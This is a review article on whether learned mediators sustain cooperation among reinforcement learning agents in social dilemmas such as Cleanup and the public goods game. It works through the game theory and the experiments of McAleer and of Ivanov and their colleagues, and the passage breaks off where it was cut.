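# Do learned mediators sustain cooperation in sequential social dilemmas? The experimental evidence

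## Social dilemmas, mediators and what a test of them must show

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of players who let it choose their moves, or that advises players how to move. Economists and computer scientists worked out most of the theory. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Since about 2021, researchers in that field have placed mediators among learning agents in games where private interest conflicts with the common good, and in some cases they have trained the mediator too.

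Such games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting, at least in the short run and sometimes whatever the others do, yet all agents do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) use in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show what a mediator can do, each agent receives 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 7 and the cooperator loses 5. Defecting therefore adds 5 to an agent's payoff whatever the other does, raising it from 2 to 7 against a cooperator and from −5 to 0 against a defector. If both agents follow this reasoning, each receives 0, although cooperation would have given them a social welfare, the sum of their rewards,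 of 4.

### Dilemmas that run over many steps

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that a single choice is a poor model of overfishing or of neglecting a shared irrigation canal. It proposes the sequential social dilemma, which runs over many steps in a changing environment. Cooperation in such a dilemma is a property of an agent's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In the paper's Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. A policy of constant firing counts as defection, though no single shot does. Because aggression varies by degree, researchers have to choose the threshold at which a policy counts as defecting.

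The formal setting is the Markov game. At each step, every agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment's current state, and picks an action. The state and the agents' joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent seeks to maximise the expected sum of its own rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state and a single step.

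*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave the definition that the field still uses for sequential social dilemmas with more than two agents. It compares a set of cooperative policies with a set of defecting ones by the average payoff of each as the number of cooperators varies. A game is a sequential social dilemma if universal cooperation gives a higher payoff than both universal defection and cooperating among defectors, and if defectors get higher payoffs than cooperators when cooperators are many (greed), when they are few (fear), or both. The prisoner's dilemma contains both greed and fear. Nobody can calculate these payoffs for a complicated game, so Hughes and colleagues measured them by training agents in altered versions of the environment that forced some of them to cooperate or to free-ride. *SocialJax* (Guo,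 Shi and colleagues, 2025), a newer test suite, applies the same conditions to its own environments.

Most of the agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each learns only from its individual reward and shares no parameters with the others. Leibo and colleagues point out that such an agent treats the others as part of the environment, which therefore changes as they learn. They call this a form of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how its neighbours learn. A mediator therefore can't deter an independent learner just by announcing a punishment, as it could a human player. The agent has to experience the punishment during training, probably many times, before its policy changes.

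### Public goods, Harvest and Cleanup

The two broad classes of social dilemma are public goods dilemmas, in which an agent makes a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares, and commons dilemmas, in which an agent has to refrain from depleting a shared resource. Hughes and colleagues built one game of each type, and recent work such as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the same two classes.

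In the plain public goods game, each of N agents holds one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor n, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and split equally among all agents. An agent's reward, measured as its gain over the unit it started with, is n/N times the number of contributors, minus 1 if the agent itself contributed. Each contribution therefore returns less than one unit to the giver, while the group as a whole gains n − 1. With three agents and n = 2, each gets 1 if all contribute and 0 if none does. If only one refuses, it gets 4/3 and the two contributors get 1/3 each.

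Harvest is a commons dilemma on a grid. Each apple is worth 1, and apples grow back only near other apples. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, a bare spot has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple when at least three apples lie within two squares, 2% when there are two, 0.5% when there is one, and no chance when there are none. A patch stripped bare therefore stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports that selfish learners did well early in training because they were clumsy at picking apples. As they improved, they emptied the map sooner, until the average time at which they took an apple was only a tenth of the way through the episode. With a perfectly even harvest, it would be halfway through.

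Cleanup is the public goods game in the same style. Apples grow in a field, but their growth slows as waste collects in a separate river, and stops once the waste reaches a critical level. New waste appears with probability one half at each step until it covers 40% of the river. Every episode begins with the waste just above the critical level, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning brings no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the field.

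In Hughes and colleagues' versions of Cleanup and Harvest, five agents play, each with a view of 15 by 15 squares. Each can fine another agent 50 points by giving up 1 point of its own. The selfish baseline agents still failed to reach good outcomes in either game, so the option to punish did not solve the problem. Both games are still used, and Guo and colleagues' suite contains Cleanup and three Harvest maps.

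Cleanup is harder for a mediator than Harvest, because in Harvest every agent can show the same restraint, whereas in Cleanup, as Eccles and colleagues observe, collective return is highest when some agents clean while others eat. When Hughes and colleagues gave all five agents an aversion to earning more than their neighbours, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. A mediator in Cleanup must therefore decide which agents do the unrewarded cleaning and give them a reason to accept it.

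### Signals, advice and delegated moves

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) ranks third parties by their power. The weakest can only announce a plan to everyone, and self-interested players will follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own move alone. A "correlator" has somewhat more power because it picks a plan at random and privately tells each player only that player's part. Next is a mediator in the strict sense, which moves for the players who delegate to it, and the most powerful is a dictator, which moves for everybody.

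An acting mediator chooses moves only for the agents that have opted in, who form the coalition. A recommending mediator only suggests moves or policies, which agents may ignore. A correlation device is any source of signals that lets agents coordinate their choices. The signals need not contain advice; a coin that everyone can see is enough. In some schemes, agents also send information to the mediator. In the communication equilibrium that *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* describes, each player first sends the mediator a private message and then receives a private signal.

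The standard for advice that players will follow is the correlated equilibrium. A mediator implements one, in the words of *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013), when it proposes a strategy "to every player separately and privately" and following the proposal is in each player's interest. Formally, let p be a probability distribution over joint moves. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every move a that i may receive as advice and every alternative b,

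Σ p(a, others' moves) × [uᵢ(a, others' moves) − uᵢ(b, others' moves)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and uᵢ is agent i's payoff. Given what the advice reveals about the others, no agent expects to gain by disobeying.

Such advice can raise payoffs substantially in some games. In Chicken, with the payoffs given by Leibo and colleagues, two agents get 3 each if both yield and 0 if neither does; if only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Agents that randomise independently in equilibrium yield half the time and earn 2 on average. A public coin that names the one to yield raises this average to 2.5. A mediator that advises each agent privately can raise it to 8/3 by choosing with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields". Neither agent gains by disobeying if the other obeys. An agent told to yield expects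 2 from either move, because the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm. An agent told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, so it gets 4 by obeying and would get 3 by yielding.

None of this helps in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that receives the advice to cooperate gains 5 by defecting if its partner obeys, and 5 if its partner does not. No belief about the partner can make obedience worthwhile, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, however clever the signal. The same holds in any one-shot game where defection is strictly dominant, the plain public goods game among them. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, accordingly treat recommendation as the weaker instrument, though one with wider use, because many institutions can advise people and few can move for them. (Whether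 learning agents obey advice that theory tells them to ignore is a matter for measurement.)

### What delegation adds

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator as a reliable entity that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a way specified beforehand. It cannot enforce anything, since any agent may play the game directly. Its strength is that its moves can depend on who has opted in. In the prisoner's dilemma the mediator's rule is to cooperate for both agents if both opt in, and to defect on behalf of an agent that opts in alone. The game then has three choices, with the row agent's payoff first:

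| | Defect | Cooperate | Opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Opt in** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

The first and last rows show that opting in does as well as defecting against a partner that defects or cooperates on its own, and better by 2 against a partner that opts in. Opting in is weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better. The temptation to exploit a cooperative partner is gone because an agent that opts in never cooperates with one that stays out.

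Opting in is only weakly better than defecting, which matters for learning agents. If each agent is certain that the other will defect, neither gains by opting in, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the mediated game. If an agent's partner opts in with probability q and otherwise defects, opting in earns 2q and defecting earns 0. Early in training q may be small, which makes the reward for opting in small and noisy. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in larger groups, where agents must coordinate, possibly spontaneously, to discover the value of opting in together.

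The general concept is the mediated equilibrium. A mediator specifies, for each possible coalition, a probability distribution over the joint moves of its members. If unanimous opting in is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, the mediator has produced a mediated equilibrium. Davis and colleagues note that every correlated equilibrium corresponds to a mediated one but not the reverse, as the prisoner's dilemma above shows.

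They also give an example that resembles Cleanup. Ten people each have a job to run on one of two machines. The good machine carries no penalty unless all ten use it, in which case each person's penalty is 1. The bad machine's penalty is always slightly more than 1. Nobody ever prefers the bad machine, so without delegation all ten use the good one and their penalties total 10. If everyone delegates, an acting mediator can pick one person at random, put that person's job on the bad machine and put the other nine jobs on the good one. Each person's expected penalty is then only slightly more than 0.1, and the total is the lowest possible. If anyone doesn't delegate, the mediator puts everybody else on the good machine, so that person's penalty is at least 1.

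*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) is the journal version of Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory. Its most useful result for the experiments, as Ivanov and colleagues report it, is that every symmetric game (one in which the agents are interchangeable) has a mediated equilibrium that maximises social welfare. The argument is short if only one agent at a time can opt out. Let W be the highest total payoff that N agents can reach. If all agents opt in, the mediator picks an outcome with that total and assigns the roles at random, so each agent expects W/N. If one agent opts out, the mediator uses the fact that every finite symmetric game has a Nash equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy, perhaps a randomised one, and expect the same payoff v. It plays that strategy for the remaining agents, so the outsider can expect no more than v. Since N times v cannot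 exceed W, v is at most W/N, and opting in is at least as good as staying out.

This result establishes that a mediator and an equilibrium exist, but not that a learning algorithm will find the mediator or that agents will settle on the equilibrium once the mediator is in place. It also depends in large part on symmetry. When jobs differ in size, Davis and colleagues show that the best mediated equilibrium can cost about 21% more than the optimum with two players and costs that rise linearly with load. If costs can depend on load in any way, mediators offer no worst-case improvement over ordinary Nash equilibria. The argument above also ignores agents that leave in groups. Monderer and Tennenholtz were chiefly interested in equilibria that withstand such departures, but Ivanov and colleagues set that aim aside for their learned mediator because the number of groups to check grows exponentially.

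Finally, the lottery works only if its loser cannot back out, because the person whose job lands on the bad machine would do slightly better by moving it. In a long game of Cleanup, this problem can recur at every step, since an agent that is cleaning while the field is full of apples is no longer in a symmetric position. How long an agent must stay in after opting in is therefore part of the mechanism.

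### Advice backed by a threat

A mediator that recommends actions can help sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, with a discount factor of δ per round, and the mediator advises them to cooperate until one defects and to defect forever after that. An agent that obeys receives 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects receives 7 now and 0 from then on. Obeying is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 5/7 (about 0.71). If δ is the chance that another round will follow, the game must last at least 3.5 rounds on average. The threat is credible because an agent facing a permanent defector can do no better than defect in return.

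Reinforcement learners usually meet this condition easily. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. But 5/7 is enough only if the partner notices a defection at once. If it goes unnoticed for k rounds, the defector collects 7 in each of them and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 5/7. With a discount factor of 0.99, that holds for up to 33 rounds. This number is only an illustration, because a step of Cleanup is not a round of the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent picking apples out of sight of the river could easily take longer than that to learn that nobody is cleaning it.

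The threat of punishment stops working if both agents know which round is last. In the last of ten rounds, no one can be punished later, so both agents defect. In the ninth, both know they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so the threat is empty and they defect again. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so advice cannot sustain cooperation in any round. The acting mediator avoids this problem because opting in is weakly dominant within a single round and does not depend on future rounds.

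Harvest and Cleanup episodes end after a fixed 1,000 steps, so the argument applies to them in principle. In practice, its force depends on whether the agents know which step they are on. Leibo and colleagues gave their agents only an image of the nearby squares, but Ivanov and colleagues included the step number in the observation when agents could opt in only at intervals. Cooperation among learners may also unravel slowly or not at all, because they have an incentive to defect in one round only after they have learned to defect in the next.

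### What to ask of each experiment

A test of a mediator must first show whether, and how often, agents that pursue their own rewards opt in when they are free to refuse. If they cannot refuse, the mediator is a central planner. High social welfare alone does not show that the mediator sustains cooperation, because experimenters can reach the same welfare by giving every agent the group's total reward. Ivanov and colleagues object that this "makes the setting itself more cooperative" and leaves the original conflict of interest unexamined.

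Whether an agent can disobey afterwards matters just as much. An agent can decline to join an acting mediator, but once it joins, it cannot choose its own actions again until the commitment ends. It can disobey a recommending mediator at every step, so the experimenter has to report obedience as well as welfare.

The problem is different with two agents than with three or more. If one of two agents stays out, the coalition has only one member, and there is no reason for the mediator to cooperate on its behalf. With three or more agents, one that stays out may benefit from cooperation among the rest, which is the usual form of free-riding. Success with two agents is therefore weak evidence that a mediator would succeed with ten.

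A test should state what information each party has. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, classify acting mediators by the information they have, and the experiments differ in this respect. The mediators of McAleer and colleagues can respond to the moves that agents outside the coalition have chosen in the same round. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator that acts on who is in the coalition and what those members observe. The first type can make more precise threats, but it needs an information advantage that it may not have in a real deployment.

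Results can also depend on whether the agents share a neural network. Many experimenters run all agents on one network to save computing time. Guo and colleagues do this for their main training curves and offer separate networks as a slower alternative. When agents share a network, an update that makes one agent exploit the others makes them all do so at once, and the gain from exploitation disappears. Ivanov and colleagues kept their agents separate for this reason.

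Even separate agents that trained together may cooperate only because none of them has discovered a deviation that earns more reward. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable". Eccles and colleagues tested what was sustaining cooperation in Cleanup. They trained a selfish agent beside four agents that reciprocated its behaviour, and it learned to clean. They then put several copies of it into a game without the reciprocators and let them keep learning. Cleaning and collective reward soon fell, so the reciprocators had been sustaining the cooperation. An equivalent test for a mediator would leave the mediator in place, freeze its policy and those of the agents that use it, and train one new selfish agent against them for long enough to find out whether refusing to use the mediator, or disobeying it, earns more reward than cooperating.

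## Delegating for a whole episode in two-player Cleanup

In 2021, McAleer and colleagues tested two acting mediators with independent learners in Cleanup. Both agents learned to opt in to one mediator every time but never learned to opt in to the other. The mediators played the same cooperative policy when both agents joined and differed only in what they did when one agent joined and the other stayed out.

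### The Punishing Mediator and the Pareto Mediator

McAleer and colleagues first defined both mediators for games in which each agent moves once. Each agent submits a move and states whether it opts in. The mediator sees every submission, then moves for the coalition K of agents that opted in. Let s be the joint move the agents submitted and s′ the joint move that takes effect.

The Punishing Mediator is their name for the main approach in earlier theory. If anyone stays out, it solves

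minimise Σ uⱼ(s′) over all agents j outside K, subject to s′ⱼ = sⱼ for each of them.

If everyone opts in, the mediator instead maximises Σ uᵢ(s′) over all agents. When some agents stay out, its objective excludes the coalition's payoffs, so it accepts any loss to coalition members that lowers the outsiders' total.

The Pareto Mediator changes nothing unless at least two agents opt in. It then solves

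maximise Σ uᵢ(s′) over all agents i in K, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in K and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every j outside K.

The name comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. But the constraint protects only the coalition, so the mediator's actions may harm an outsider.

McAleer and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both agents opt in and submit "defect", they would get 1 each, so the mediator substitutes mutual cooperation and each gets 2. If both opt in but only one submits "defect", that agent would already get 3, more than any other outcome would give it, so the mediator leaves the moves alone and the cooperator gets 0. The submitted move therefore works as a fallback that sets the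 lowest payoff an agent will accept. The best strategy is to submit "defect" and opt in. It never earns less than any alternative, and it earns more than all of them against a partner that does the same.

The Punishing Mediator would also produce cooperation in this game, where it defects for an agent that joins alone and the punishment does not reduce that agent's reward. The two mediators differ in games where hurting an outsider also hurts the coalition.

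### Two propositions about two players

Proposition 1 is that delegating to the Pareto Mediator is weakly dominant in a two-player game. Whatever move an agent has in mind, submitting it and opting in gives a payoff at least as high as playing it independently. If the other agent stays out, the mediator changes nothing, so the payoff is the same either way. If the other agent opts in, the mediator's constraint guarantees at least the payoff from the submitted moves. This proof works only for two players, because with three or more, a single refusal no longer leaves the original game unchanged.

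Proposition 2 concerns social welfare. It states that any pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomised moves) in which both players delegate to the Pareto Mediator has at least as high a total payoff as any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. This is false as stated. In the following game, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
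| **b** | 0, 2 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| **c** | 0, 2 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, (b, b) is an equilibrium with a total of 8. If both players opt in and submit a, the mediator leaves them at (a, a), with a total of 7, because no other outcome gives the row player at least 5 and the column player at least 2.

Delegation by both players is an equilibrium, although its total payoff is lower than that of an equilibrium of the original game. If the row player submits b or c instead, the submitted moves would give the row player 0 and the column player 2. The mediator then picks the outcome with the highest total that meets those minimums, which is (1, 9), and the row player's payoff falls from 5 to 1. If the column player changes its submission, the mediator picks (9, 1) and the column player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Neither player gains by opting out, because a is each player's best reply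 to a.

One step of the proof wrongly assumes that when the original equilibrium is better for both players than the submitted moves, the mediator's replacement will be at least as good for both as that equilibrium. The mediator's rule only requires an improvement on the submitted moves, and the outcome with the highest total may heavily favour one player. The error doesn't affect Proposition 1 or any measured result, but it removes the general guarantee that agents who settle on delegating will do at least as well in total as they could have without the mediator.

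### Random games, matching and restaurants

McAleer and colleagues then tested both mediators on simple learning agents in three kinds of one-shot game. These agents usually choose the action that has yielded the best rewards so far, but sometimes choose at random, less and less often over time.

The random games had payoffs drawn independently between 0 and 1. With two players and two actions each, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator's total payoff. It did worse as the number of players or actions grew, and very few agents opted in to it in games with many actions. The games were small because the mediators searched every possible outcome. These games are weak evidence about social dilemmas, since only one in 144 random two-by-two games has the payoff ordering of a prisoner's dilemma.

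In the matching game, all agents name a partner at the same time, and each earns a reward only if its partner names it too. The Pareto Mediator pairs up unmatched agents in the coalition. The Punishing Mediator breaks up any match between a member and an outsider, so both lose their reward. Agents earned much more with the Pareto Mediator than with the Punishing Mediator or in the original game, and this advantage grew with the number of agents. The original game gets harder as the group grows. If ten agents choose at random, each has only a one in nine chance of being named by the agent it chose. But this is a coordination problem. An outsider gains nothing from a match between two other agents, so the game doesn't test whether the mediator can deter free-riding.

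The restaurant game is closer to a practical application. Agents reserve tables at 300 restaurants, each with a capacity of 1 to 10. McAleer and colleagues estimated the agents' tastes from Yelp reviews in Massachusetts. If n agents reserve at a restaurant with c places and n is larger than c, each gets on average c/n of the value it places on a meal there. The Pareto Mediator takes the outsiders' reservations as fixed and assigns the members to the remaining tables. It moves a member only to a restaurant it predicts the member will like at least as much as their original choice. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a member whose chosen restaurant is crowded might prefer a guaranteed table somewhere slightly worse.

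The Punishing Mediator sends all its members to a restaurant that an outsider has chosen. If 99 members follow one outsider to a restaurant with ten places, each of the 100 people has a one in ten chance of eating. The members therefore give up nine tenths of the value of their meals to punish one person.

When the Pareto Mediator had access to the agents' true preferences, it came close to the total utility that a central planner would achieve by assigning all the agents to restaurants. McAleer and colleagues then gave it a wrong model of those preferences. An agent's true utility for a restaurant became a predicted part plus α times a random private part between 0 and 1, with α = 2, and the mediator had access only to the predicted part.

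If its model is wrong, the mediator can no longer guarantee that no member will be worse off. Suppose it predicts that an agent values its chosen restaurant at 0.6 and another at 0.7. If the private parts are 0.9 and 0.1, the true values are 2.4 and 0.9, and the mediator's supposed improvement leaves the agent 1.5 worse off. The agent's remaining protection is that it can learn to stay out. In the experiment, the Pareto Mediator's total remained above that of the original game and well above that of the central planner, which often forced agents into restaurants they disliked. The freedom to refuse therefore also benefits the group, because agents use information that the mediator lacks when they decide whether to join.

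### The Cleanup experiment

The Cleanup experiment had two agents, while Hughes and colleagues' version had five. Each agent saw the map from above, could move in four directions and had to be near an object to interact with it. Each could also fire a beam that penalized a nearby agent. McAleer and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty, but they cite an open-source version of Cleanup by Vinitsky and colleagues. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used Vinitsky and colleagues' code with the same penalties as in Hughes and colleagues' version.

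Each agent learned independently, updating its own policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. In the first step of an episode, each agent could hand over all its later moves to the mediator. The choice was binding, so the commitment window was the whole episode.

McAleer and colleagues trained the mediators' policies beforehand. They obtained the cooperative policy by training it to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards, and the punishing policy by training it to minimise the other agent's reward. They call these policies "pre-trained", which suggests that the policies stayed fixed while the agents learned. The mediators then behaved as follows:

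| Who opts in | Pareto Mediator | Punishing Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | Cooperative policy for both | Cooperative policy for both |
| One agent | Both agents play their own policies | Punishing policy for the agent that joined, while the other plays its own policy |
| Neither agent | Both agents play their own policies | Both agents play their own policies |

With the Pareto Mediator available, the agents learned to opt in 100% of the time, and their average and minimum rewards were much higher than in the original game. With the Punishing Mediator, the agents never learned to opt in. Their average reward was similar to that in the original game, but their minimum reward was much lower.

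The low minimum is puzzling because agents that never opt in are playing the original game. One possible explanation is that agents still opted in occasionally by chance during training, and whenever only one did, the mediator punished the other severely. McAleer and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they measured rewards over windows of 100 episodes, so a few such episodes could affect the figures.

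Their text gives no reward figures for Cleanup, and it reports neither the number of training runs nor how much they varied. By contrast, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) reports ten training runs of PPO agents in the same open-source Cleanup. A gap between always and never opting in is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise, and the payoffs explain it well. It is less certain how large the welfare gain is and whether another training run would divide it between the two agents in the same way.

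The experiment also cannot show whether cooperation lasts within an episode, because an agent that has opted in cannot leave. It tests only whether agents keep joining from one episode to the next. McAleer and colleagues propose future work in which agents can delegate during an episode.

### Why exploration defeats punishment

Both mediators make delegation by both agents an equilibrium if the cooperative policy is good enough for each agent. The difference lies in what happens while the agents are still learning. Let B be what an agent earns without a mediator and W what it earns if both opt in. Under the Punishing Mediator, let P be the payoff of an agent that opts in alone and T the payoff of the partner that it punishes. If the partner opts in with probability q, opting in is better than staying out when

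q(W − T) > (1 − q)(B − P).

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 2, W = 10, P = −8 and T = −10. The condition becomes 20q > 10(1 − q), so opting in gives a higher expected reward only if the partner opts in more than a third of the time. If opting in is one of ten possible first actions and untrained agents choose among them at random, q starts at 0.1. An agent then expects −6.2 from opting in and 0.8 from staying out. Learning makes both agents opt in less often, which lowers q and makes opting in even worse. McAleer and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that an agent that tried delegating usually found that its partner had not, and that both then received low rewards. They do not report how often untrained agents opted in, and an initial rate above the threshold might have led to the opposite result.

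With the Pareto Mediator, the advantage of opting in is q(W − B), which is 0.8 in this example when q = 0.1. But opting in never lowers an agent's payoff, and the more often one agent opts in, the more the other gains by doing so. The learning signal may still be noisy. McAleer and colleagues updated their agents every 1,000 steps, so if episodes had Cleanup's usual length of 1,000 steps, each update used only one delegation decision from each agent.

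The Punishing Mediator cooperates only if everyone opts in, so its problem gets worse in larger groups. If each of an agent's nine partners opts in half the time, independently of the others, all nine opt in during only one episode in 512. In almost all the remaining episodes, an agent that opts in has to help punish someone.

These results count against punishment that also harms the agent that joined, but not against making cooperation conditional. In the Cleanup experiment, the Pareto Mediator also withholds cooperation from an agent that stays out, but it does so by leaving both agents to their own policies, so the agent that joined is no worse off than in the original game. Monderer and Tennenholtz's result for symmetric games doesn't require maximal punishment either, since the mediator can play an ordinary equilibrium on behalf of the agents that remain. McAleer and colleagues did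 not test a punishment of intermediate severity, so their experiment doesn't show how severe punishment can be before learning agents stop opting in.

### Whether both agents gain

McAleer and colleagues say the rate was 100% because delegating weakly dominated not delegating. Proposition 1 does not establish this for Cleanup, because its proof relies on the constraint that every member earns at least what it would have earned from the submitted moves. The mediator in Cleanup has no such constraint and plays a policy trained to maximize total reward. That policy could keep one agent at the river while the other eats, and the agent at the river might do better in the original game.

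The constraint is hard to apply in a long game. In a one-shot game, the mediator can look up the payoffs that the submitted moves would have produced. In Cleanup, it would need the total reward each agent would have received by following its own policy for the whole episode, and those policies change as the agents learn. The mediator that Ivanov and colleagues later trained estimates this kind of counterfactual value.

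The gap matters in a prisoner's dilemma by Ivanov and colleagues, which adds an option for the second agent to give up its own payoff to raise the total. A mediator trained only to maximise the total learned to choose that option for the second agent. The second agent was better off defecting, so it opted in just 0.2% of the time.

Cleanup gives a mediator the same incentive if the agents' positions differ. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) used a version with four agents, two starting near the apples and two near the waste. These starting positions never changed, so the cleaning could fall to the same agents in every episode. The paper therefore reports each agent's return and the lowest return as well as combined measures. Its proposed training method gave all four agents fairly similar returns.

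Random starting places, which that paper describes as Cleanup's original arrangement, would make each agent's role depend more on chance. An agent that cleans in one episode might eat in the next, and its average reward could rise even if it lost in some episodes. But agents choose whether to delegate after seeing their surroundings, so an agent that starts by the river might refuse because it foresees having to clean. McAleer and colleagues also optimised the cooperative policy separately for each agent, which would have allowed one agent to become the permanent cleaner.

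Their finding that the minimum reward rose is evidence against such an outcome, though one agent could still have lost. If two agents earned 2 and 10 in the original game and 5 and 9 with the mediator, the average would rise from 6 to 7 and the minimum from 2 to 5, but the second agent would have lost 1. The 100% rate of opting in is better evidence, because each agent learned from its own reward and could have stayed out. However, these agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which put about 95% of the total weight on the first 300 steps, so an agent that ate early and cleaned later could find delegation attractive even if it earned less over the full episode.

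The agents may also have compared delegation with a poor alternative. Once both opt in every time, neither uses its own policy, so neither has much opportunity to improve it. A new selfish agent that stayed out and trained against the partner's unused policy might earn more than it would by joining, particularly if the partner still did some cleaning under that policy. McAleer and colleagues did not report testing this. The agents' willingness to join is well supported for the policies they had learned, but nobody knows whether they would still join against an opponent trained to exploit them.

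### Delegation in larger groups since 2021

Between 2022 and October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an acting mediator with more than two agents in Cleanup, Harvest or Melting Pot (a suite of multi-agent test environments that includes Cleanup), although a less visible one may exist. Ivanov and colleagues tested only matrix games and short repeated games, and left larger environments to future work. The mediator in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes turns learning with the agents, but it decides who leads and does not play for them. *CoopEval* (2026) lets language-model agents propose acting mediators and vote on them, but in one-shot games.

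Some recent work in the gridworlds changes the agents' preferences instead. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* makes them value one another's future rewards. Other work in Cleanup has tested contracts, which leave the agents selfish but reward them for cooperating.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) is the closest recent test of delegation in a large group, though it uses an abstract game without a map or apples. Thirty language-model agents can each act alone or delegate to another agent, called a centre. Each group loses a fixed 1 per round, split equally among its members, so each member of a group of m loses 1/m. A member that delegates also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only in groups of three or more. Unlike McAleer and colleagues' mediators, the centre pursues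 its own reward, and it can take 0.4 per round from any member.

A member that joins must stay for L rounds. If the centre exploits it, it leaves at the end of that period, and the centre's own share of the cost rises by 1/(m(m − 1)). With δ as the probability that play continues after each round, the prospect of losing one member for good deters the centre only if

δᴸ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ 0.4(1 − δᴸ).

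In the simulations δ was 0.99 and L was 5, so the condition held for groups of up to seven. Long commitments are dangerous because they make the condition harder to meet. It holds only for groups of up to three when L = 20, and for no group when L = 100. These numbers don't apply to Cleanup, because a round in this game is not a step in Cleanup. But agents in Cleanup could safely bind themselves for a whole episode only because McAleer and colleagues had trained the mediator to serve them. If the mediator had interests of its own, the same commitment would remove the agents' main means of disciplining it.

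The thirty agents delegated readily, and some groups grew to 14 members. In five simulations that began with everyone under one centre, the centres took 104.4% of the total gain from delegation, which left the other members slightly worse off overall than if they had acted alone. In five that began with every agent independent, the centres took 91.9%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues required exploited members to leave at the next opportunity, but the centres could often attract replacements, so losing a member deterred exploitation less than the formula implies.

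## A mediator trained alongside 3, 10 and 25 agents in a one-shot public goods game

McAleer and colleagues trained their Cleanup mediators in advance and tested them on two agents. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator and its agents together, in groups of 3, 10 and 25. When they trained the mediator only to maximise the coalition's reward, one agent in the group of three free-rode, and there was almost no cooperation in the larger groups. When its training also took the agents' incentives into account, more than 90% of agents opted in at every group size.

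### How the mediator and the agents learn

Ivanov and colleagues designed their "Markov mediator" for games with many steps, and the one-shot public goods game is the simplest case. All agents choose at the same time whether to keep their unit, contribute it, or opt in to the mediator. Those that opt in form the coalition C, and the mediator then decides for each member whether to contribute. The commitment lasts for that one decision, though it can last longer in repeated games.

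The mediator has a policy for every possible coalition. Three agents can form seven coalitions, and 25 agents can form more than 33 million. One neural network covers them all by taking the coalition as part of its input. It picks each member's move separately because the number of joint moves also grows exponentially. The agents in the public goods game are interchangeable, so Ivanov and colleagues simplified the network further to take only the number of members as input and return one probability of contributing for all of them.

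The mediator and the agents all learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates future reward. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Each agent learns independently, with its own actor and critic.

For a given coalition C, the mediator's critic estimates the reward Vᵢ(C) of every agent i, whether or not i belongs to C. Comparing its estimates for C with and without agent i shows what membership is worth to that agent. Training this critic requires access to every agent's observations and rewards. After training, the mediator needs only the list of members and their observations.

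### What the mediator maximises

The simplest version, which Ivanov and colleagues call the naive mediator, has this objective for every coalition:

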